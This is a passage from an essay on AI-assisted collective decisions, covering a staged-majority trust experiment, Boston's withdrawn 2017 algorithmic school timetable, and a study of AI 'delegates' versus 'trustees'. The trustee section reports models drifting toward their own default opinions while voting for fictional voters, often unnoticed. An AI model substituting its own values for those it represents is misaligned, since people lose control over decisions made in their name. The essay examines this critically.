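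The chart increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.06). Participants' positions on the policies hardly changed, so the chart doesn't seem to have worked by persuading them that the decision was right.

The AI interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. If so, consulting people at length and then overruling them could undo some of the trust that explanations build.

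The experiment doesn't show whether a human author would have made a difference, because every participant read that an AI model had generated the proposals from interviews. The researchers also staged the results so that everyone lost. They used genuine recordings, but showed supporters of the higher minimum wage a selection of people who mostly opposed it, and showed opponents the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles.

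This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, and it also shows why perceived legitimacy isn't enough. The chart increased trust in a majority that didn't exist. A government could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston's attempt to change its school hours in 2017 shows what can happen when an optimised trade-off is presented to the people it affects. Many school districts stagger their start times so that each bus can serve several schools. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes* that setting these times means estimating transport costs and reconciling them with other objectives. They worked on the problem for Boston at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

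The district wanted teenagers to start school later so that they could sleep more. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), officials said that younger children would have to start earlier to limit transport costs. Equity mattered too, because schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to have the hours that parents value most, according to an account reproduced in Best Practice AI's *Transportation & Logistics*.

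The district had consulted people beforehand. Slides from Boston Public Schools describe in-person meetings and a survey that reached about 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 students. The survey found parents with opposing preferences in every school, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

The School Committee unanimously approved the change in December 2017, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. The new timetable changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a Dorchester school whose start time would move from 8:30 to 7:15. Other schools faced shifts of up to about two hours. Within days, more than 5,300 people had signed a petition against the plan, as adamg reported in *Angry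 elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (2017).

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. In a letter quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), he said the schedule would still have supported academic success but had disrupted families more than the district intended.

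On one reading, the plan failed because the district had asked parents about their preferences but not about the trade-off. Parents complained that earlier dismissal would leave them paying for after-school care, so some of the savings on buses would have become costs for families. A group of parents shown a draft could have pointed this out before the district published the final times. One parent, quoted by the parents' group Quest Parents, told officials, "I am hereby refusing your initial offer." She treated the timetable as an opening offer, although the district thought the matter was settled.

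The other reading is that the families with the most to lose blocked a fairer plan. If better-off areas already had the best hours, sharing them more equally meant taking some from parents who were well placed to organise. A petition and a crowded meeting overrepresent people who are angry and have time to attend, and teenagers who would have slept longer had less influence.

The second reading is incomplete, because Metro also reports that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was among the groups that said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. An equal distribution of start times can still place unequal burdens on families, since a parent with fixed working hours and no money for childcare has fewer ways to adapt. The protests don't show how most families would have judged the plan. A representative group of parents who had studied the actual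 timetable could have given better evidence.

Neither reading shows that the plan failed because software produced it. A committee that moved the same start time to 7:15 would probably have faced protests too. The district also used the MIT team's algorithm to plan bus routes two years in a row, and cut its fleet by 7% in 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

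### Delegates and trustees

Before the protests, Chang defended later high school start times by saying that the community had asked for them and that research recommended them, as Campus Safety reported in *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*. When people's wishes conflict with their interests, a representative can act as a *delegate*, who does what people want, or as a *trustee*, who does what the representative judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

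The same choice arises for an AI that votes or proposes rules on someone's behalf. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 fictional American voters and four models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how much the voter would benefit from each option in the short and long term, then combined the two estimates:

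benefit = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Here α is the weight on the short term. In an invented example, a "yes" vote scores 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. "Yes" wins if α is below 0.4, and "no" wins if it is higher. A trustee therefore has to choose its own weighting of a person's present against their future. The researchers also used a second method, which discounted estimated benefits over six five-year periods.

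On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave more weight to the long term voted more often for the model's *default*, the answer it gives when it isn't representing anyone. The share of votes matching the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. The change varied greatly between groups of voters.

| Fictional voters | Delegate's votes matching the default | Trustee's votes matching the default |
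|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. Among the Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit. But every model's default opinion already matched the experts on these topics, so a trustee that simply replaced the voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same improvement. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the improvement came from better judgment about the voter's interests or from the model's own bias.

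The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real people's votes or the trustees served their interests. Even so, the large shift among Republican profiles is a reason for caution about asking an AI to propose trade-offs in people's best interests. Voters can remove a human trustee whose judgment they dislike, but they may not notice when an AI substitutes its own values for theirs.

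Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users explicitly when a system acts as a trustee. An AI advising a rural patient on the liver rules could tell her that she would probably vote for D but might live longer under A. She could then question the forecast, or decide that equality between regions matters more to her than her own chances.
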